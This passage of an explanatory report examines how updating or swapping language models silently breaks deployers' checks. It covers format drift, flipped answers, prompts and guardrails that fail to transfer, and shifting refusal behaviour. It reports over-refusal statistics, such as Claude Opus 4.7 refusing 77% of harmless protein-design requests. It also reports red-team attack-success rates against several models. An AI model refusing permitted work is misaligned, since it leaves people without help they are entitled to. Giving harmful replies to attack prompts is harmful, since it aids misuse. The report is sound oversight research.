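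The critics seem to be right that these two results show changed habits rather than lost ability. But a changed habit is enough to make oversight fail, because a check works on what the model writes. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mostly because the June version capitalised the word. Suppose the welfare office tells its model to write "[refer]" whenever a question needs a caseworker, and its software looks for that exact text. If a new model writes "[Refer]" instead, it may identify every such question correctly, yet none will reach a caseworker. The software will report no error, because it treats a reply without the exact tag as routine.

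A change in the model's default answer does similar damage. If a model that guessed "unsafe" when uncertain starts guessing "safe", it will miss more of the unsafe cases it is uncertain about, yet its accuracy may rise if most of its inputs are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that software built on a model might break when the model's behaviour changed.

Newer commercial models have also regressed from one release to the next. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents correctly carry over values they have looked up and use them before they expire. Wrong values made up a larger share of the results for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-5, and the share then fell for GPT-5.2.

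### When the task is moderation

Sometimes the model whose answers flip is the one doing the checking. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) used OpenAI models to label text as toxic or non-toxic, a common job in content moderation. They took five GPT-3.5 models released between March 2022 and September 2023 and treated each of the ten possible old-to-new pairs as an update. They tested four prompts on two sets of text: 1,000 comments from news sites and similar places (41 toxic) and 174 GitHub discussions (74 toxic).

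Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than 5 points. Over all updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, the new model still got at least one prediction wrong that the old model had got right. In one case accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but 1.8% of the previously correct predictions became wrong. The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. When OpenAI updated a model without changing its name, accuracy on the comments fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose with a prompt that included two worked examples.

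On GitHub, 90% of the negative flips were toxic discussions that the new model labelled non-toxic, although only 42.5% of all discussions were toxic. The other 10% were false alarms on harmless text, which users might have complained about. Severe toxicity was also more common among these missed discussions than among toxic discussions overall.

The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` raised accuracy on the comments by 11.8 points on average and lowered it on GitHub by 16.8 points. Ma and colleagues suspect a change in training method. Such a change may have led the newer model to label fewer things toxic. Labelling everything non-toxic would score 95.9% on the comments, where toxicity was rare, but only 57.5% on GitHub. If the newer model did label fewer things toxic, a moderation team that tested only on the comments would have adopted a weaker check because its score went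 up.

Sending uncertain cases to a person would not have caught most of these failures. Ma and colleagues estimated each model's confidence by asking the same question 20 times. In 63.8% of negative flips, all 20 answers agreed.

### Training a new model to keep old successes

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained a new image classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images the old one had labelled correctly. When both classifiers had the same design, this method reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of cases and left the error rate almost unchanged, at about 30%.

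Echterhoff and colleagues, mostly at Apple, adapted the idea for language models fine-tuned for a particular task. Developers often do this fine-tuning by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a general model, and they have to train a new one when the general model changes. Echterhoff's method, MUSCLE, trains the new adapter a little further on the same task. At each word, training pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities if the adapter predicts the word correctly, and towards the old model's if it doesn't.

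The MUSCLE paper tested its method on updates of the Llama, Vicuna and Phi models. Llama 2 was barely better than Llama 1 at choosing the most sensible ending for a passage (72.9% against 72.7%), yet 10.3% of all cases were negative flips, which Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong. MUSCLE cut these by about 40%, to 6.1% of cases, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the reduction must come from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can have fewer negative flips. But total errors fell by only about a quarter, so the method also seems to specifically preserve the old model's correct answers.

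The method helped least when the new model was much better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it removed at most about 5% of the negative flips on multiple-choice tasks. On school maths, where Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems, it removed 2% of the negative flips and lowered accuracy by 3 points. In one other case, the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips rose slightly. Imitating the old model may also carry over its biases, a possibility Echterhoff and colleagues did not examine.

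Later papers describe a similar trade-off. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects an image classifier's accuracy on existing categories when developers add new ones, but warns that the classifier may learn the new ones less well. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the flip rate when teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions, so that the model does not lose too many correct answers as it becomes more cautious.

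These methods mainly help whoever trains the model. MUSCLE needs the word probabilities of both versions and assumes both split text into the same fragments. Deployers who access a closed model over the internet usually can't train it this way, so they have to find the flips after the update or guess where flips will occur.

### Predicting which answers will flip

Sheng and Lu tested whether such guesses are possible. They studied six updates: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, Gemma 1.1 to 2, and Llama 2 to 3. They treated the last as a special case, because Llama 3 was so much stronger that Llama 2 had few right answers to lose. The other five gave these ranges on six benchmarks:

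| Benchmark | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, hard science | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School maths | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Harder maths | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Programming | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Programming | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

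One of the lost answers was to a question about a teacher who gives five dance classes every weekday. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen 3, which scored 3.1 points higher on that benchmark, calculated as if she taught one class a day and answered $2,925.

Some of the rates look worse than they are. The models scored close to chance on GPQA, so many of the old right answers were probably lucky guesses that any change could undo. The 55% comes from Mistral, which lost 248 of its 449 right answers on MATH while its accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Yan and colleagues divide by all the problems in a test, and MATH has 5,000, so their method would give a rate of only about 5%.

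To predict the flips, Sheng and Lu started with the new model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log probability of each word fragment. They then added other signals one at a time and checked whether the prediction improved. Some came from a single version, such as the gap between its two top options. Others compared the versions. Likelihood drift, for instance, measures how much the update changed the probability of the new model's answer y:

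$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y) - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y)$$

NLL is the average negative log probability per word fragment, so a positive Δ means the update made this answer more likely. A related signal compares the two versions' probabilities for all the likely next fragments, and another compares their internal states.

Sheng and Lu scored each prediction by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip above a random answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other predictive signals rarely added much. Confidence was usually enough on school maths too, though it scored lower there, from 0.62 to 0.78. On the harder maths problems it scored only 0.57 to 0.68, and likelihood drift clearly improved the prediction for three of the five updates. Likelihood drift helped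 most often on programming, perhaps because a program the model writes fluently and confidently can still contain a fatal mistake. But on HumanEval it raised the score by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral one. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

The old model's low confidence in an answer predicted a flip fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly at all on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64), so the flips were not simply the questions it had barely got right.

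All these scores depend on knowing which of the old answers were right, and a deployer serving live requests usually doesn't know that. When Sheng and Lu removed that information, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong. The scores for some comparisons between versions fell less. On HumanEval, the score for likelihood drift fell from 0.80 to 0.76 for the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5.

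Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, using a signal that compares the versions. They report three cases:

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using the comparison | Flips repaired using confidence | Net change in accuracy using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
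| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Random selection would have repaired about 10%. The net gains are weak because some of the requests sent back to the old model are ones it gets wrong and the new model would have answered correctly. The only improvement was on HumanEval, and it amounts to about three of the 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, and a deployer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

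The models were all small (7 to 9 billion weights) and openly downloadable, and none used a separate reasoning phase. The flip rates therefore shouldn't be applied directly to the large commercial models of 2026, which make far fewer mistakes, and so have less room for flips, on these benchmarks. The prediction method is also hard to apply to closed models, because many of their providers don't reveal the probabilities or internal states it needs. Comparing versions requires running both on every request, which the deployer can do only until the provider shuts down the old one.

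## Prompts and output formats that a new model reads differently

Deployers usually keep their prompts when they change models. Only 8% of the migrations in Kim's sample modified one. The new model can read the same plain-English instructions, but it may weigh them differently. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from everything in its input, and its training determines how much weight the instructions get against the user's question, any examples and the model's own tendencies. The welfare office used one model to test its rule against deciding who is entitled to a benefit, so the result may not hold for another.

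### The same instruction on different models

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an instruction that stopped working in Fable 5.2. Developers who want quick replies sometimes add a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows it. In Anthropic's tests, the line didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking first, at least at medium effort and above. Thinking counts towards the maximum length of the reply, so if the maximum is low, the model can reach it before writing any answer.

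If the welfare office's judge relies on that line and a low reply limit, it may start returning empty verdicts after the switch. The API reports that the reply hit its limit, but software that ignores this may count an empty verdict as a pass.

Models can also settle conflicts between instructions differently. The office tells its assistant to refer entitlement questions to a caseworker, but it may also have told the assistant to answer every question as fully as possible. When a tenant asks whether she qualifies for housing support, one model may follow the first instruction and refer her, while another may follow the second and answer in full.

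Few studies have directly measured how differently a new model reads existing prompts and output formats. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored agent state and measured how often each still complied under pressure. Gemma complied 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. GLM therefore failed to comply about twice as often as Gemma, a gap of 3.3 points (95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.2). The shared state affected Gemma's behaviour most and GLM's hardly at all.

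### A renamed field

The office also relies on its prompt to route urgent cases. The assistant ends each conversation with a short record for the office's software. In the prompt, the office asks for the topic, a summary and the urgency, which can be "high" or "low". The old model nearly always included a field named `urgency`, so the programmer wrote `record.get("urgency", "low")`, which reads the field and falls back to "low" if it is missing. The fallback seemed sensible because most cases aren't urgent and the old model left the field out only occasionally.

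The new model writes `"urgency_level": "high"` for a family that faces eviction the next morning. The rating is correct and the output follows the prompt, but the program finds no field called `urgency`, so it files the case as low urgency and reports no error.

Suppose 200 of the month's 10,000 conversations are urgent, and the old model marked 190 of them. After the change, none of them reaches a reviewer through this route. The caseworkers' random sample of one conversation in fifty would include about four of the 200, but they might read those only after the eviction. An empty queue might make someone suspicious, but if the new model renamed the field in only a fifth of its records, the queue would fall from 190 to about 152, which could be mistaken for a quiet month.

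In *Better Models* (July 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher reported a similar fault in which newer Claude models, unlike older ones, sometimes added invented fields to otherwise correct file edits. People noticed because the coding tool Pi rejected those edits.

The office could likewise make its program reject any record without the expected field, or send it to a person. It could also have the hosting company's software enforce the format by ruling out any next word that would break the required structure. This ended the failures in Ronacher's runs. It guarantees that the field has the right name, but the model can still put the wrong value in it. Switching models can also remove the enforcement. For organisations that manage their own encryption keys, Anthropic offers it on Claude Opus 5.5 but not on Fable 5.2.

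In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much of the decline from GPT-5.5 to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was due to formatting. They ran each model 50 times on each of 300 prompts that set exact requirements for the reply. Under strict scoring, the success rate fell from 64.6% to 60.7%, but it fell by only 0.04 percentage points when the scoring tolerated surface differences in format. The share of replies that failed on format alone rose from 5.1% to 9.0%. A program that needs the exact format would have rejected about 75% more replies for formatting, though people reading them might not have noticed a decline.

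The update before that, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, had slightly reduced format failures. On knowledge and maths questions, which asked only for a final line with the answer, all three models had format failure rates of 1.5% or less, so simple formats may carry over more reliably than complicated ones.

### A service with 5.3 million chats a month

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues at Verint (2026) followed one prompt from a retiring model, Claude 3 Haiku, to 11 candidate replacements. The prompt is from Verint's question-answering service, which handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, mainly for contact-centre staff. It instructs the model to answer only from the documents supplied, to return the answer in XML (text with labelled tags), and to set a flag when it can't answer. The flag is an oversight procedure, because Verint would rather give users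 an "I don't know" than a confident wrong answer.

The XML requirement eliminated two candidates, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because they couldn't follow it consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until Casey and colleagues added examples of correct output to its prompt. They don't report trying this on the OpenAI models, which might also have needed only examples.

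The team then tested the other nine on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test, and on an internal set of questions about customer-service documents. (The paper lists 51 questions in the internal set, but its percentages only fit 94.) Claude 4 Sonnet graded the answers, and the team allowed for its errors by comparing its grades with those three people gave to a sample. The changes in correctness below are estimates in percentage points, relative to Claude 3 Haiku.

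| Model | "I don't know", internal | "I don't know", HotpotQA | Change in correctness, internal | Change in correctness, HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.7% | 5.5% | – | – | Retiring |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 7.5% | +9.9 | +7.2 | Rejected as too slow |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.3% | 8.0% | +12.8 | +8.2 | Suitable |
| Nova Micro | 11.7% | 4.0% | −9.3 | −1.3 | Rejected on correctness |
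| Nova Lite | 4.3% | 10.5% | +0.7 | +2.4 | Rejected, no clear gain |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2.1% | 4.0% | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for file processing |
| Nova Pro | 5.3% | 4.0% | +5.6 | +6.8 | Suitable |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.3% | 2.5% | +0.6 | +3.4 | Rejected, no clear gain |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 4.3% | 2.0% | +5.6 | +5.5 | Rejected on style |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 3.2% | 3.5% | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as main model |
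| Qwen3-235B | 1.1% | 4.5% | +9.1 | +5.6 | Suitable |

The old prompt transferred well. Six of the nine models were correct more often than Claude 3 Haiku on both sets, with 90% intervals for the difference entirely above zero. A stronger model might do better even with a prompt that suits it badly, so these results alone don't show that the prompt suited the new models. But the team also tried to improve the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and mostly failed.

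Casey and colleagues tried three ways of rewriting the original prompt. First, they wrote two versions by hand following Amazon's advice, one with the key instructions in capitals and the other also asking for evidence from the documents. Neither was clearly better than the original, though the capitals looked promising. Second, they used Amazon's automatic tool, which produced a prompt that lowered correctness on HotpotQA by 3.3 points. Third, they used MIPROv2, a program that searches for prompts that score well on training questions. Its two best prompts gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the internal set but nothing on HotpotQA, and for several other ways of scoring it returned the original. They concluded that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models", but said that more work might find a better one.

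The "I don't know" flag transferred less evenly. On the internal set, Claude 3 Haiku used it for 11 of the 94 questions and Qwen3-235B for one. That difference probably isn't chance, though many of the others come down to a few answers and could be. Claude 4.5 Haiku used the flag less than the old model on the internal set and more on HotpotQA, so a deployer can't call it more or less cautious overall. Small changes to the prompt may matter too, since Nova 2 Lite used the flag for seven internal questions instead of two when the key instructions were in capitals.

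A drop in flags may be good news if the new model finds answers that the old one missed. The higher correctness scores suggest that this often happened. But if the welfare office sent every flagged question to a caseworker, a drop like Qwen3-235B's would cut those referrals to about a tenth. The office would then need to know how many of the answers that were no longer flagged were wrong. Casey and colleagues' procedure rejects a model if its "I don't know" rate rises significantly, but not if the rate falls.

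A more direct test would supply documents that don't contain the answer, so that the flag is always the right response. The team did this for half of MIPROv2's training examples but don't report doing it in the model comparison.

### Tursio's missing instructions

The company Tursio makes software that turns plain-language questions into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model it was built on, but 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

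Many of the failures involved rules that the prompts had never stated. When a question asked for a trend "over time" or for the "last three months", GPT-4.1 tended to leave out the sorting step. It also shortened column names so they no longer matched the database. GPT-4.5-preview had similar problems, and it sometimes used the wrong output format or added messages such as "could not find" that the software couldn't interpret. Format errors like these show up quickly because they stop the program, but a query without its sorting step can still run and return a plausible list in the wrong order.

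OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, that the new model follows explicit instructions more closely and is less likely to infer unstated ones. Tursio spelled out the rules in its prompts, which grew from a few lines to about a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months, and the company says its new procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks.

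Tripathi and colleagues don't give the number of tests, so the 2% could be a handful of failures or hundreds. The perfect score afterwards is also weak evidence, because the procedure is to keep revising the prompts until the tests pass.

Tursio's experience conflicts with Verint's less than it seems to. Tursio's prompts already passed every test on the old model, so a new model could only match that score or fall below it. Claude 3 Haiku made plenty of mistakes at Verint, so a new model could correct more answers than it newly got wrong. Casey and colleagues compared only totals, so their service may have had at least as many negative flips (right answers that became wrong) as Tursio's.

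### Prompts trimmed or tuned for one model

Long prompts cost money, so deployers have a reason to cut anything that seems to make no difference. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested what happens when a prompt cut down for one model moves to another. They used six open models and one task, rewriting programming instructions as logical statements. The prompt contained a worked example of 1,749 characters. For each model, a program deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion only if the output stayed the same. It removed 65% of the text on average, and tended to delete explanatory prose and keep labels and logical structure.

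The researchers then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other five models. With randomness off, 22 of the 30 moves to another model gave usable output, which was 78% accurate on average, and the other eight gave none. With some randomness, and a new set of prompts that the program had shortened for that setting, 28 moves gave usable output, which was 75% accurate.

The prompts that were cut the most worked worst on other models. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 word fragments of the example, but other models given the same fragments were less than 50% accurate on average. Qwen 2.5 32B needed about 63 fragments, and its version failed on all five other models. Gemma 2's version had about 90 fragments, worked on all five other models and was 97% accurate. The study covered only one task and two test inputs, but the explanation is plausible. Text can be redundant for a model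 that would do the right thing anyway, while another model may still need it.

The welfare office could lose a guardrail this way. It might find that its current model never rules on entitlement, even without the instruction not to, and delete the instruction to save money. When the office later replaced the model, the prompt would no longer tell the new one not to rule on entitlement.

Providers now encourage deployers to cut their prompts when they upgrade. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every old instruction, because older models needed more help and the extra detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. Another OpenAI guide, which Willison (2026) quotes, recommends starting with "the smallest prompt that preserves the product contract". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut over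 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The advice may well improve ordinary performance. But coding evaluations are unlikely to reveal the loss of a restriction that rarely applies, so deployers should test each guardrail before deleting it.

Prompts tuned for the highest score on one model also transfer unevenly to others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 trials in which a prompt tuned on one model was used unchanged on another. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually also improved results on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, but by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

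*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) got less encouraging results when it moved tuned system prompts between models. On a test of whether one text follows from another, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and about one answer in ten differed from what the receiving model had given without the borrowed prompt. Earlier work reviewed in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) found that the best prompt templates don't carry over even within one family of models. These studies mostly measure whether the extra benefit of tuning survives a move, but a prompt can lose that benefit and still work adequately, as Verint's did.

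### Which instructions survive a swap

On this evidence, an instruction is most likely to keep working on a new model if it states the whole rule and includes an example. Examples fixed Qwen3-32B's XML, and explicit rules fixed Tursio's queries. General directions such as "answer only from these documents" also seem to keep working, at least when the new model is stronger than the old one.

Rules that the old model inferred are more likely to break when the model is replaced, as are exact output formats and instructions about how the model should think. An instruction that lets the model decide something, such as when to say it doesn't know, may still work but take effect much more or less often.

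None of these studies directly tested a prohibition like the office's rule on entitlement. Breaches of such a rule may be too rare for tests of this size to detect. Suppose the old model broke the rule in one in 1,000 relevant conversations and the new model breaks it in five in 1,000. A test of 200 relevant questions, the number Casey and colleagues took from HotpotQA, would show no breach by the new model about 37% of the time.

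## Safety behaviour that changes between releases

The welfare office's prompt states the rule on entitlement, so staff can test a new model against it. Deployers also depend on limits they never wrote down. Suppose that before launch the office's staff asked the assistant to help forge a landlord's letter, and it refused every time. A forgery filter would then have seemed a waste of money. The refusal works as a sixth check with its own catch rate, but the office has no setting or alert for it, and probably no test.

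Refusals like this come from training. A model first learns from a large body of text, and its developer then trains it on examples of good replies. Next, the developer has the model write many replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores cover qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and users' approval, and they all affect the same weights. Adjusting one score to make the model friendlier can therefore make it more likely to agree with a false claim, or less likely to refuse. The office has no record of such a change. Its prompt, filter and thresholds stay the same, and so does the model's name if the office uses an alias.

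### Fewer refusals by design

Sometimes the developer changes refusals on purpose, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. This worked against openly malicious requests, but people could get the same information by hiding their intent. The new method scores the reply instead. During training, each reply to a safety-related request earns a reward

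$$r = h \cdot s$$

where s measures how well the reply follows OpenAI's content policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. To take invented numbers, a bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1 and earn 0.1, while a reply that gives general information and leaves out the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6 and earn 0.6. A full answer to a dangerous request has s = 0 and earns nothing. Training therefore moves the model away from bare refusals and towards partial answers.

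OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, models refused anything that looked too much like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits replies that would make harm materially easier, but allows general information that wouldn't. If someone asks how people hide savings from a benefits check, a model trained on the old policy would probably refuse, but one trained on the new policy may give an overview. OpenAI would count that overview as safe, but the welfare office, which has no say in the policy, might not.

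The change was an improvement by OpenAI's measurements. Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and showed the replies to outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the new-style replies safe, against 87% of the old-style ones, and found the new-style reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5's failures were also milder than those of o3, an earlier reasoning model. Among unsafe replies on dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, OpenAI's automated grader scored the new-style model slightly lower on safety for malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the extra failures were probably less severe.

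### Eight releases under the same attacks

People outside OpenAI have measured a similar fall in refusals. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix tested four models that accept both text and images, then ran the same tests on a successor to each. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, half text only and half with an image. Raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored its harmfulness from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), giving 82,256 ratings. They also marked default refusals, which are stock replies that decline to help.

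The table gives the older model's figure first. An attack counts as successful even if the reply is only mildly harmful, and the last two columns show shares of all ratings.

| Models | Attack success | Moderately harmful or worse | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 15.2%, 12.7% | 62.8%, 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 5.7%, 8.2% | 12.9%, under 2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 53.4%, 43.4% | 2.1%, 0.8% |
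| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 30.9%, 26.9% | 31%, about 40% |

Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. For GPT, most of the increase was in mild harm. "Mildly harmful" ratings rose from 4% to 14%, while ratings of very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. Whether GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor depends on which harms a deployer cares about. Claude got somewhat worse on both mild and severe harm, with very or extremely harmful ratings rising from 3.2% to 4.4%.

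The change also depended on the type of input. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the attack success rate fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts but rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with an image. If the welfare office had tested only typed questions before switching, it would have seen a small improvement and missed that attacks succeeded three times as often in the part of the service where residents upload photographs of their letters.

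Some of these differences may come from the raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, apparently with no overlap, so a stricter second group could have made the newer models look worse. Strictness alone wouldn't explain why Pixtral and Qwen improved, though. The figures above match the paper's ratings, but its main text gives a much lower attack success rate for GPT-4o (about 4 to 7%), which doesn't match them.

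Ford and colleagues argue that evaluators should score refusal separately from harmfulness, and GPT shows why. The lowest harm rating covers both a refusal and a harmless answer. For GPT-4o, 81% of ratings were in that category, made up of 63% refusals and 18% harmless answers. For GPT-5 it was 73%, nearly all harmless answers. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that GPT-5 had lost its protection. Someone who looked only at harm scores would see a modest change and miss that the model now avoided harm in a different way. GPT-4o depended heavily on refusing: when it did engage, raters found at least mild harm 52% of the time, against 27% for GPT-5. (This isn't a like-for-like comparison, since GPT-4o had already refused many of the prompts.)

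Part of the fall in refusals is probably a change in wording. The raters counted only generic refusals, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a reason and suggest alternatives when it declines. But if the welfare office's software counts generic refusals to find people who keep trying to misuse the assistant, its count on prompts like these would drop from about 63 per hundred hostile requests to fewer than one. The office might then conclude that the abuse had stopped.

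Confusing refusal rates with harm scores can also mislead researchers. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to a high refusal rate, but by their own count Claude Sonnet 3.5 refused far less often than GPT-4o or Qwen VL Plus. Most of its harmless replies engaged with the request.

### Updates within a family and swaps between vendors

A newer release isn't reliably safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) found signs that safety did not improve steadily across four generations of Google's Gemma models. A deployer choosing between a vendor's next version and a rival's model also needs to know which switch is likely to change safety behaviour more.

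Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, conclude that refusal behaviour is fairly stable within a model family and differs more between families. They tested 21 openly downloadable models and measured how often each one refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful replies to harmful prompts. Across the models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily hard to misuse. These are some of the results on one benchmark, OR-Bench:

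| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The largest gaps are between model families. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to about 3 of the 655 harmful prompts, while DeepSeek R1 7B did so for nearly 200. A deployer that replaced the Llama model with the DeepSeek one would hear few complaints, because the new model also refuses fewer harmless requests.

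Stability within families is less certain. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful replies), partly because the test covered few generations of each. Results also varied a good deal within families. On a hate-speech benchmark, Llama 2 refused 6.6% of harmless prompts, Llama 3 refused 17.1%, and Llama 3.1 refused 8.6%, which Al Hasan and Biswas describe as a rise from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. The harm figures are also less reliable than the refusal figures, because the two AI judges that graded the replies agreed almost perfectly on refusals (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on harm (0.36).

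Commercial models can also change abruptly within a family. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests for help with protein design. A third of the requests were harmless, a third were borderline and a third involved toxins or dangerous organisms. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the harmless requests, and Opus 4.7 refused 77%. All three already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7 was no safer there. Of the 23 requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were harmless, which makes them negative flips. The update from 4.5 to 4.6 had changed almost nothing, and a deployer that skipped testing the next update for that reason would have missed the change.

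People notice when a model is too cautious, because users complain or an automated process stops. It can be much harder to notice that a switch to another vendor's model has lost refusals. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse, and tried each one five times on each model. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused every time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once in 75 attempts.

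Moving to a smaller model from the same vendor can reduce refusals nearly as much. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11% of the attempts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%, while the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45%. Google's redirect from `gemini-2.5-pro` to a Flash model could carry the same risk, although RefusalBench tested neither model.

A refusal may not come from the model's weights. In the main test, 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals had the same stated reason, safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that they were measuring Anthropic's whole service, including any filters around the model. If so, a provider could change which requests are refused without retraining the model, and the same model might behave differently through another company's cloud. The deployer's system prompt can also affect refusals. In a smaller test of five models, changing it moved the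 refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models by 27 to 87 percentage points, but Claude's by less than 7. A deployer that rewrites its prompt for a new model may therefore change its refusals without meaning to.

Specialised models may have had little safety training. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes one for cybersecurity that had no safety training beyond basic instruction training, and strongly recommends adding filters. When paired with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, the cybersecurity model rejected 99% of malicious test requests.

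An update to the next version of a similar-sized model from the same vendor will probably keep more of the old refusals than a swap will, but the deployer still needs to run the tests, as Opus 4.7 shows. With a new vendor, or a smaller or specialised model, the deployer should assume that no refusal has carried over until it has tested the ones it depends on. In the forgery example, the office could ask both models for the letter in many ways, with and without an uploaded image, and record separately whether each one refused and whether its reply would have helped with the forgery. If the new model does worse, the office needs a filter before it switches.

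### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

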